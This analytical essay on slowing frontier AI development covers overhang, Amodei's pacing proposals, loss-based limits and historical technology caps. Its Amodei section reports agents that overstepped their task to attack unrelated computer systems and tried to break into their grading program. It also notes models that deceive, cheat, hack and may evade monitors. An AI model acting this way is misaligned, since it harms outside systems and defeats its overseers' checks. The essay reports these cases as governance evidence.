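Progress that continues behind a limit does not disappear when the limit ends. Suppose a limit lasts T months, and a fraction f of normal progress continues out of sight. When the limit ends, users can quickly gain

f × T months of progress

and the lasting delay is only (1 − f) × T months. With a one-year limit and f at one half, six months of progress arrive at once and six months are lost for good.

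f is close to 1 for a limit on release, because the stronger model already exists. Fable 5, for example, went back on sale the day after the government lifted its controls. A ban on training new models stops more, but chips and algorithms could still improve. If the computation needed for a given capability kept falling to a sixth of its level each year, and a developer's stock of chips grew 2.5-fold during a one-year ban, the developer could resume training with the equivalent of fifteen times its earlier computing power.

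AI Impacts' *Are There Examples of Overhang for Other Technologies?* describes a search for such jumps in other technologies, using several hundred graphs of technical progress from 21 historical case studies and a database with 135 entries. An example would show a steady trend, a pause caused by something outside the technology, and then rapid growth back towards the old trend because an important input had improved during the pause. The search found no good example.

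Land speed records came closest. Record-setting stopped in 1939 with the Second World War, and significant progress did not resume until 1963. By then, private buyers could get jet engines developed for military aircraft. Records rose very quickly for two years, but they did not quite reach the earlier trend and then stalled again. Progress in optical cables and particle accelerators also paused and then rose rapidly, but those pauses came from engineering difficulties. Alcohol might have become much cheaper to make while the United States banned it from 1920 to 1933. Price data are missing, but a sudden fall in cost seems unlikely because Americans drank less after the ban than before it.

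AI Impacts suggests several reasons why jumps are rare. Governments seldom lift restrictions completely. In 1974 American scientists halted experiments that combined DNA from different organisms, and when they resumed a year later they worked under strict guidelines. A ban also scares off investors and students, who may not return. A ban on a technology can also slow progress in its inputs, because their makers lose an important customer. Jet engines kept improving without demand from racing cars, but AI developers buy a large share of the world's most advanced chips, so a ban on AI could slow progress in chips.

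These reasons apply well to a long ban on AI development but poorly to a limit on release, under which developers keep hiring, buying chips and training models for their own use. The longer such a limit lasts and the more useful internal models become, the larger the jump in the capability of released models when it ends. Avoiding that jump therefore requires slowing frontier development as well as releases.

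### Amodei's two essays

In September, Dario Amodei gave two reasons for slowing AI development. The first was that AI had been advancing much faster since the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its successors. The second was an incident in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked computer systems unrelated to their task and tried to break into the program that graded them. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm could take over the entire internet and perhaps cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

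Calls for a pause date back to 2023, but Amodei thinks they made little sense then because researchers could learn little about the dangers from such weak models. Today's models can deceive, cheat and hack, so researchers could use an extra year or two to study and fix those faults. Amodei's plan would begin with embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside a company with much the same access as its employees. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, with government support where competition law stood in the way. Finally, democratic governments would seek agreement with authoritarian ones. Anthropic immediately committed to embedded evaluators and has since begun working with them.

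Amodei (2026) published the follow-up, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, on 30 November. It outlines a law that would require risk assessments, testing and audits, embedded evaluators, a speed limit to prevent full recursive self-improvement, and a slower frontier in general. The speed limit is a waiting period before a company may use a new model to improve the next one. Amodei proposes 60 to 90 days for the law, according to Parekh (2026), in *AI*, but Anthropic has adopted only 14 days, as an experiment. The wait applies only to capabilities research, so staff can use the model for other work from the start.

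A rough calculation shows how much the length of the wait matters. Suppose a company finishes a frontier model every eleven weeks, about the interval between Anthropic's Fable releases this year, and each model makes research 20 percent faster than the one before. With a 14-day wait, the company would lose about two days of progress every eleven weeks, and with a 60-day wait, about ten. A 90-day wait is longer than the interval between models, so the company could never use its newest model to develop the next one.

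Anthropic's shares rose about 8 percent in early trading on the day it announced the waiting period and its six-week delay in pretraining. This suggests that investors did not expect these measures to cost the company much.

### A limit on pretraining loss

A rule that slows the frontier needs some way to measure it. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, argues for pretraining loss. A language model assigns a probability to every token that might come next in a text. Its loss is the average of

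−ln(p)

where p is the probability it gave to the token that actually came next. A model that always gave the right token a 40 percent chance would have a loss of 0.92, and one that gave it 50 percent would have a loss of 0.69. Researchers also call this number log-perplexity. Pachocki regards better prediction as the main source of surprising new abilities, and it continues to register progress after models have outgrown the usual benchmarks.

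Pachocki expects further "transformative capabilities" when loss reaches about 0.68 to 0.70, and expects models at that level to be harder to monitor and more aware of being tested. The milestone for crossing one of Pachocki's common limits might be a successor to the tools that now look for warning signs in a model's written reasoning. Loss would take four and a half years to fall by 0.1 at the pace of 2022–2025, but less than eight months at the pace since February 2026.

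Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but...*, points out that Anthropic splits text into more tokens per word than OpenAI does, which lowers its loss per token and makes the two companies harder to compare. If two models predict a passage equally well, with a total loss of 90, the one that splits it into 100 tokens has a loss of 0.90 per token and the one that splits it into 150 has a loss of 0.60. Dividing total loss by the number of characters, and testing every model on the same text, removes the discrepancy.

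Deliberate cheating is a more serious problem. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) describes a hypothetical model that never produces the letter Z. The model could be extremely capable, but its loss would be infinite because it would assign zero probability to any word containing that letter. Auditors would notice this trick, but they might miss subtler ones unless they had access to the company's training methods and data.

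### Kaplan's objections

Kaplan answered on 4 December by publishing Anthropic's loss curve and explaining why loss alone would make a poor limit. Loss does not reflect reinforcement learning, the later training stage in which developers reward a model for succeeding at tasks such as solving problems and writing code. Kaplan's best evidence comes from OpenAI's models. *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) reports their scores on Anthropic's capabilities index.

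| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | About 0.90 | 127 |
| o1 | About 0.90 | 142.5 |
| o3 | About 0.90 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | About 0.88 | 137 |

A loss limit of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, which was 12 points more capable. Three of Anthropic's Sonnet models also differ in capability, scoring 130, 133 and 140 at nearly identical loss. Kaplan concludes that loss gives "a lower bound on model capabilities but not an upper bound", so a model with low loss will be capable, but one with higher loss may be too.

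The longer record supports Kaplan. Mowshowitz (2026) observes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that the loss of OpenAI's models hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came almost three years later. A limit set in 2023 slightly below GPT-4's loss would have allowed nearly all the progress between those two models.

A limit could also change how companies train. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, summarises two of Kaplan's concerns. The first is that companies would rely more on reinforcement learning, which has its own problems with producing models that behave as intended. The second is that they could use the waiting time to find better training methods, creating another overhang, this time of ideas. Larsen and colleagues add that a rival could steal those ideas, or that a company that broke the agreement could catch up very quickly.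 Larsen and colleagues would also limit research on training methods.

Pachocki anticipated part of this criticism by proposing limits based on loss "and other measurements" and listing progress outside pretraining as a difficulty. The disagreement is therefore mostly about which other measurements to add. Kaplan wants a capability score for the finished model, tests of whether it can evade safety monitors, and an estimate of how much AI is speeding up AI research, all checked by embedded auditors. METR spent eleven weeks on that last estimate and could only place it between about 1.3 and 3. Larsen and colleagues still favour even a simple loss limit because it would gain some time and give companies a standard to improve on.

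A legal limit would face the same difficulty. The SAFE AI Act, a proposal before Congress, would let the government require limits on how fast capabilities grow, and officials would have to choose a measure of capability that companies could not easily train around. Most of the act's provisions would not begin for 18 months. At 14 points a year, the frontier would gain 21 points in that time, nearly the gap between GPT-4o and o3.

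### Who sets the pace, and whether to stop

Dave Karpf, who studies technology and politics, objects to letting AI companies design their own limits. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) argues that every part of the September plan would benefit Anthropic, which was leading the race and preparing to sell shares to the public. He accepts that Amodei's concern is sincere but writes that Amodei was "not worried enough to delay going public".

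Karpf is particularly sceptical of embedded evaluators. Banks accept supervisors in their offices because governments require it and can fine them heavily. An evaluator who works beside Anthropic's engineers, with the same skills and a fifth of their pay, will eventually apply for a job there. If the company pays evaluators well instead, they will depend on it, as the accounting firm Arthur Andersen depended on Enron, the energy company whose fraud it failed to expose.

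METR's assessment supports parts of this argument and weakens others. METR took no money and published a conclusion that was awkward for Anthropic, so evaluators inside a company can tell the public something useful. But Anthropic decided which evidence readers could see, and no law required it to let METR in. Karpf somewhat overstates Amodei's faith in self-regulation, since the September essay called for governments to require evaluators and the November one proposed a law. The waiting period fits Karpf's description better, because Anthropic set itself a much shorter one than it recommends for everybody.

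Other critics want development to stop. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) compares the industry to a car doing 90 kilometres an hour in thick fog near the Grand Canyon. Häggström argues that the driver should brake to a halt, and that Amodei's offer amounts to slowing to 85. Even if dangerous capabilities were six generations of models away, a 14-day wait for each generation would add up to only twelve weeks.

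Amodei calls a halt "infeasible and undesirable", arguing that authoritarian states might build powerful AI first, that the benefits in medicine and elsewhere are too great to give up, and that careful developers can build it safely. Amodei adds that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise.

Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, disputes the claim about safety. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Lifland (2026) expects that making the risks very small would take many years of slower progress, far longer than the American lead over China would allow. Lifland would therefore pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that the United States was serious, and then negotiate an international slowdown. If China refused, American companies would resume research as slowly as they could without falling behind.

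A six-week delay fits easily within a lead of three to seven months, so Anthropic can keep its current measures whatever China does. A pause of several years would need China's agreement, and if negotiations failed, American companies could lose much of their lead before resuming development. Lifland accepts that risk because the alternative is to build superintelligent AI before anyone knows how to control it. Amodei's slower pace makes sense only if a year or two of extra research would be enough to learn how to control it.

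## When caps lasted and when they eroded

Amodei and Lifland disagree about how long AI developers can hold back. Earlier caps on AI and other technologies have lasted from 19 days to more than half a century.

| Case | How long it held | What held it | What ended or weakened it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supersonic passenger flight | 53 years over American land, still in force | High costs, the overland ban | Ways to keep the boom quiet, a company with an aircraft to sell |
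| Nuclear power in the US | More than 30 years without a new start | Licensing costs, slow growth in demand, cheap gas | Demand from data centres, licensing reform since 2025 |
| Human challenge trials | Rare for decades, about a year for COVID-19 | Ethics committees, little extra profit for drug companies | Low-risk volunteers, better treatment |
| Heritable gene editing | Since 2015, with one known breach in 2018 | Scientists' norms, national laws, embryo testing | Well-funded start-ups since 2025 |
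| Face search | Six to nine years | The reputations of a few large companies | Published methods, a start-up with no reputation to lose |
| LaMDA | 22 months | Google's fear of embarrassment | ChatGPT |
| GPT-2 | 9 months | OpenAI's choice | A copy by two students, no strong evidence of misuse |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 9 weeks for general ability, at least five months for hacking | Anthropic's choice | New safeguards, then a Chinese open-weight model |
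| Order of June 2026 | 19 days | An export-control letter | A new classifier, promises of early access for officials |

The caps on supersonic flight, nuclear power, challenge trials and gene editing have each lasted more than ten years. The other five were shorter. A cap counts as ended here when people can get the withheld capability from at least one supplier. The face search cap therefore ended when Clearview began selling the capability to police, even though Google never did.

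### Seven conditions

Seven conditions might explain why some caps last. The counts below are judgements about which conditions held while each cap was in force, and a reader could reasonably judge a few differently.

| Condition | Lasting caps that met it | Short caps that met it |
|---|---|---|
| A cost floor that does not fall | 2 of 4 | 0 of 5 |
| Few capable suppliers | 2 of 4 | 4 of 5, at first |
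| Violations that are easy to see | 3 of 4 | 4 of 5 |
| Little advantage to a rival who defects | 4 of 4 | 1 of 5 |
| An acceptable substitute | 4 of 4 | 4 of 5 |
| A harm that engineering cannot remove | 4 of 4 | 3 of 5 |
| A rule that is hard to repeal | 4 of 4 | 0 of 5 |

The caps that lasted differ most from those that eroded in how much a defector could gain and how hard the cap was to repeal. Foreign airlines could not sell Americans faster domestic flights, and Chinese reactors could not supply power to Ohio. Google, by contrast, stood to lose its main business to a chatbot.

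The lasting caps also rested on rules that no one who stood to gain could lift alone. For example, thousands of separate ethics committees would have had to change their minds about challenge trials. Anthropic, by contrast, could release Mythos-class models as soon as its own staff were satisfied, and would earn money by doing so. Korzekwa thinks regulation can hold back very valuable technologies partly because the officials who decide do not share in the gains.

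These two conditions overlap, because a rule is easier to keep when nobody is trying to remove it. The American bar on applications for heritable editing is a clause in a spending bill and lapses unless Congress renews it each year. It has survived since 2015 mainly because few people wanted it gone. The supersonic ban seemed secure for fifty years, but the FAA proposed a replacement within 13 months of a president asking for one.

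Every cap with a cost floor lasted, so a cost floor may be enough to hold a technology back. It isn't necessary, because the caps on gene editing and challenge trials also lasted, though both are cheap.

Every lasting cap had an acceptable substitute, and so did most of the short-lived ones, but the substitutes stayed acceptable for longer under the lasting caps. A subsonic jet compared with Concorde about as well in 2003 as in 1976. Customers who lost Fable 5 in June could use Opus 4.8, which was nearly as good, but few would have been content with it a year later, judging by how quickly OpenRouter's customers switch models.

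Engineers have weakened several caps by reducing the harm that justified them. *Duffy proposes rule for manufacturers to make civil supersonic aircraft* (Rowe, 2026) noted that NASA was already testing an aircraft that makes only a quiet thump when the government proposed to lift the overland ban. Anthropic doubled the number of researchers and engineers working on safeguards in the month before it released Fable 5. On 28 May it cited "swift progress" on safeguards as the reason it could soon sell such models to everyone, according to Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Plans Wide Release of Mythos-Level AI Models in Weeks* (2026). But a harm that engineers cannot remove does not guarantee a long cap, since Google released a chatbot that was still unreliable.

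Neither the number of suppliers nor the visibility of violations distinguishes the caps that lasted from those that eroded. Very few companies could have built LaMDA or Mythos Preview, while many laboratories could edit an embryo. Visibility helps a cap last only if someone can punish the violator. OpenAI released ChatGPT publicly, and Google responded by releasing its own chatbot.

The cap on gene editing has one known breach, the 2018 births, even though the tool is cheap and nobody can tell by looking at a child that someone edited the embryo. The world learned of those births because He Jiankui announced them, so there may have been others. The cap on GPT-2 ended within a year, even though rivals had little to gain by publishing a similar model. The feared harm did not appear, and OpenAI no longer had much reason to continue. Face search reached the police even though the company that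 first withheld it lost nothing by doing so.

### Korzekwa's lessons and geoengineering

Korzekwa's lessons come from studies of nuclear power, challenge trials and solar geoengineering. Geoengineering is the most extreme of the three financially. Korzekwa estimates that it could bring benefits of $1–10 trillion a year at a cost of $1–10 billion. Even the lowest benefit is a hundred times the highest cost. Many governments could afford it alone, but none has done it.

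Those who would benefit most say they lack research on whether the method works and is safe. The research is missing largely because climate scientists and activists have opposed the necessary experiments. Korzekwa isn't surprised that nobody has deployed the technology yet, since it would act within months or years and the damage from warming is still fairly low. But these reasons don't explain the shortage of research.

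Geoengineering doesn't have a high minimum cost, and its harms remain uncertain. But it meets the condition about rivals, because a country that cooled the planet would share the benefit with everyone else and could not charge for it. Korzekwa thinks society had enormous sums at stake in all three cases, but any one actor might have stood to gain closer to $10 billion than $1 trillion.

Korzekwa also finds that norms are strongest when enforceable rules support them, and that scientists have the most influence while a technology is young. Norms also vary by place, and Italy banned nuclear power while France built dozens of reactors. Accidents and scandals, such as the Fukushima disaster and the Tuskegee syphilis study, can support a norm for decades. However, opponents may cite them because they are memorable rather than because they changed anyone's mind.

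Two of these lessons apply poorly to AI. AI is no longer a young field whose leaders can make a subject taboo, and many people have built careers in it. Korzekwa also argues that limits on deploying nuclear power slowed its development. But AI developers can learn from using their models internally, and METR's findings at Anthropic suggest that they learn a good deal this way.

### Technologies that people delayed or abandoned

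*Paths Untaken* (2022), a Verfassungsblog essay by the law and AI governance researcher Matthijs Maas, gives a much longer list of cases. Some are delays, such as English investors' neglect of mechanised sawmills for centuries because they wrongly believed Parliament had outlawed them. Others are deliberate decisions not to proceed, many of them military. Edward Teller's design for a bomb 670,000 times as powerful as the one dropped on Hiroshima was never built. Governments undertook or considered between 31 and 38 nuclear weapons programmes and abandoned most of them.

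Maas argues that people underestimate how common restraint is, because the weapons governments built are far better known than the ones they decided against. Historians may also assume that an abandoned technology could never have worked, even when its sponsors gave it up because of a treaty, public pressure or fear of the consequences.

The opposite error is just as easy to make, because a list of technologies that people did not pursue will include some that nobody much wanted. The United States gave up Project West Ford, which put about half a billion copper needles into orbit to reflect radio signals, once communications satellites worked better.

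Critics have made this objection most forcefully about electric cars. Maas attributes their decline after the 1900s to a view that petrol cars were more masculine and better suited to touring. The critics think poor batteries are a far more likely cause, and note that batteries improved about fivefold between 1990 and 2020. Defenders of the list reply that the two explanations are hard to separate, because people thought of electric cars as feminine partly because they made shorter trips and did not need cranking by hand. That is fair, but they are conceding that the technology shaped the preference. If better batteries would have removed the prejudice, the case is weak evidence about restraint.

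Technologies that one actor gave up voluntarily tended to take a long time to develop without yielding a profitable product along the way, to belong to a single institution, or to repel the public. In August 2022, three months before ChatGPT, Maas judged these features weak or absent in AI, and does not claim that restraint will be easy. The argument that AI can yield profitable products during its development has become much stronger since then.

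### Competition as a selector

Allan Dafoe, who directs frontier safety and governance at Google DeepMind, argued in a 2025 interview with the careers organisation 80,000 Hours that a society can ignore a new technology for as long as its competitors do. Once one group gains an advantage from it, the others must adopt it or lose resources, territory or customers to that group. Technology opens a door, he said, and "it's military–economic competition that forces us through". His argument gives a reason to expect that useful technologies will eventually be adopted. It bears more directly on caps than Bostrom's completion conjecture, which is about what people will be able to build rather than what they will end up using.

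Dafoe's main example is Japan under the Tokugawa shoguns, whose restrictions on firearms Maas also lists. The government gathered the gunmakers in one place and paid them not to make guns, though historians dispute how completely Japan gave guns up. The policy lasted about two centuries, until Commodore Matthew Perry arrived from the United States in 1853 with steamships and cannon and demanded trade. After 15 years of upheaval, a new government set out to learn everything it could from Western industry. Maas takes the case to show that restraint can last for centuries, while Dafoe takes it to show that other countries decided when it would end.

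Both readings fit the facts. Japan could keep to its choice for so long because the sea protected it, much as distance protected American utilities from Chinese reactors. The military half of Dafoe's argument also fits two of the nine cases closely. American airlines never carried passengers faster than sound, but the air force kept its supersonic jets. After utilities stopped ordering reactors, the navy went on building them for submarines and aircraft carriers.

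The abandoned nuclear weapons programmes fit the argument less well, since few technologies offer a greater military advantage. But many of the governments that gave them up relied on an ally's weapons, another case of an acceptable substitute. The argument also sets no deadline, so even if a cap lasts two hundred years, one can say that competition has not reached it yet. This makes the argument more useful for identifying fragile caps than for predicting when they will break.

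### What nine cases can show

If four of the nine caps were picked at random to have a rule that was hard to repeal, they would be exactly the four that lasted once in 126 tries. With seven conditions, each met by four random caps, at least one condition would match perfectly about once in 18 tries. A perfect match is therefore modest evidence at best, and it is weaker here because the cases were not chosen and scored before their outcomes were known.

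The cases are not independent either. Mythos Preview and the models in the June order belong to the same family. All five short caps were on software, and all four lasting ones were on aircraft, power stations or medical procedures. Software is easy to copy and improves quickly, which could explain the whole pattern even if repeal rules had no effect. Recent caps have also had little time to last, since one that began in April 2026 could be at most eight months old, however well it worked.

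The cap on face search lasted six to nine years, which might justify counting it among the caps that lasted. If so, the best predictors would still be how much a defector gains and how hard the cap is to repeal. The reasons these two factors would matter are also plausible on other grounds. The factors deserve some weight in judging AI, but a precise score based on them would not.

### How AI scores

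A cap could apply to AI's general capability, to dangerous subjects such as hacking and biological weapons, or to work in regulated occupations such as medicine.

| Condition | General capability | Dangerous subjects | Regulated occupations |
|---|---|---|---|
| A cost floor that does not fall | No | No | No, though liability adds costs |
| Few capable suppliers | For a few months | For a few months | No |
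| Violations that are easy to see | Yes, for products on sale | Not after people download a model | Yes for prescriptions and taxis, no for advice |
| Little advantage to a rival who defects | No | Partly | Mostly, for now |
| An acceptable substitute | For a few months | Yes, for most customers | Yes, human professionals |
| A harm that engineering cannot remove | Disputed | Partly | No |
| A rule that is hard to repeal | No | Not yet | Yes |

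A cap on general capability does badly on the two conditions that best distinguish caps that lasted from caps that eroded. A company that sells a better model wins customers within weeks, and the existing limits depend on company promises, an executive order and an unpublished framework. The harm is the most uncertain factor, because Amodei and Lifland disagree about how long it would take to make powerful AI safe. If Lifland's longer estimate is right, the case for a cap would last longer, but the pressure to break it would be the same.

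Caps on dangerous subjects last longer because most customers never need those capabilities, so a rival would win little business by offering them. But the buyers who do need them include armies and criminals as well as people who repair software, so the kind of competition Dafoe describes still applies. Skills for making biological weapons are easier to cap than hacking skills because far fewer people need them for legitimate work.

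A cap on a dangerous subject can also loosen without anyone repealing it. In June, Anthropic proposed that the industry score each jailbreak on how much capability it adds beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how little effort it takes to use, and how easily people can find it. The first criterion is sensible, since blocking what any free model will do achieves little, but it means that the same hacking ability counts as less severe each time an open-weight model catches up.

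A cap on dangerous AI would need to be much tighter than any of the caps that lasted. Nuclear power supplied about a fifth of American electricity throughout the decades when hardly anyone ordered a reactor. Korzekwa observes that for someone worried about nuclear waste, two plants are about twice as bad as one, so halving their number halves the problem. But a single powerful AI system might endanger the whole world, in which case a cap that stopped nine developers out of ten would not be enough.

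Regulated occupations come closest to the lasting cases. State licensing laws are hard to repeal, human doctors and teachers are available as alternatives to AI, and a hospital that breaks the rules in one state takes few patients from hospitals in another. These rules also have defenders that the supersonic ban lacked, since about a fifth of American workers hold an occupational licence and many of them would lose income if software could do the same work without one. But a licensing board that objects to AI because its errors cause harm loses its argument as those errors become rarer.
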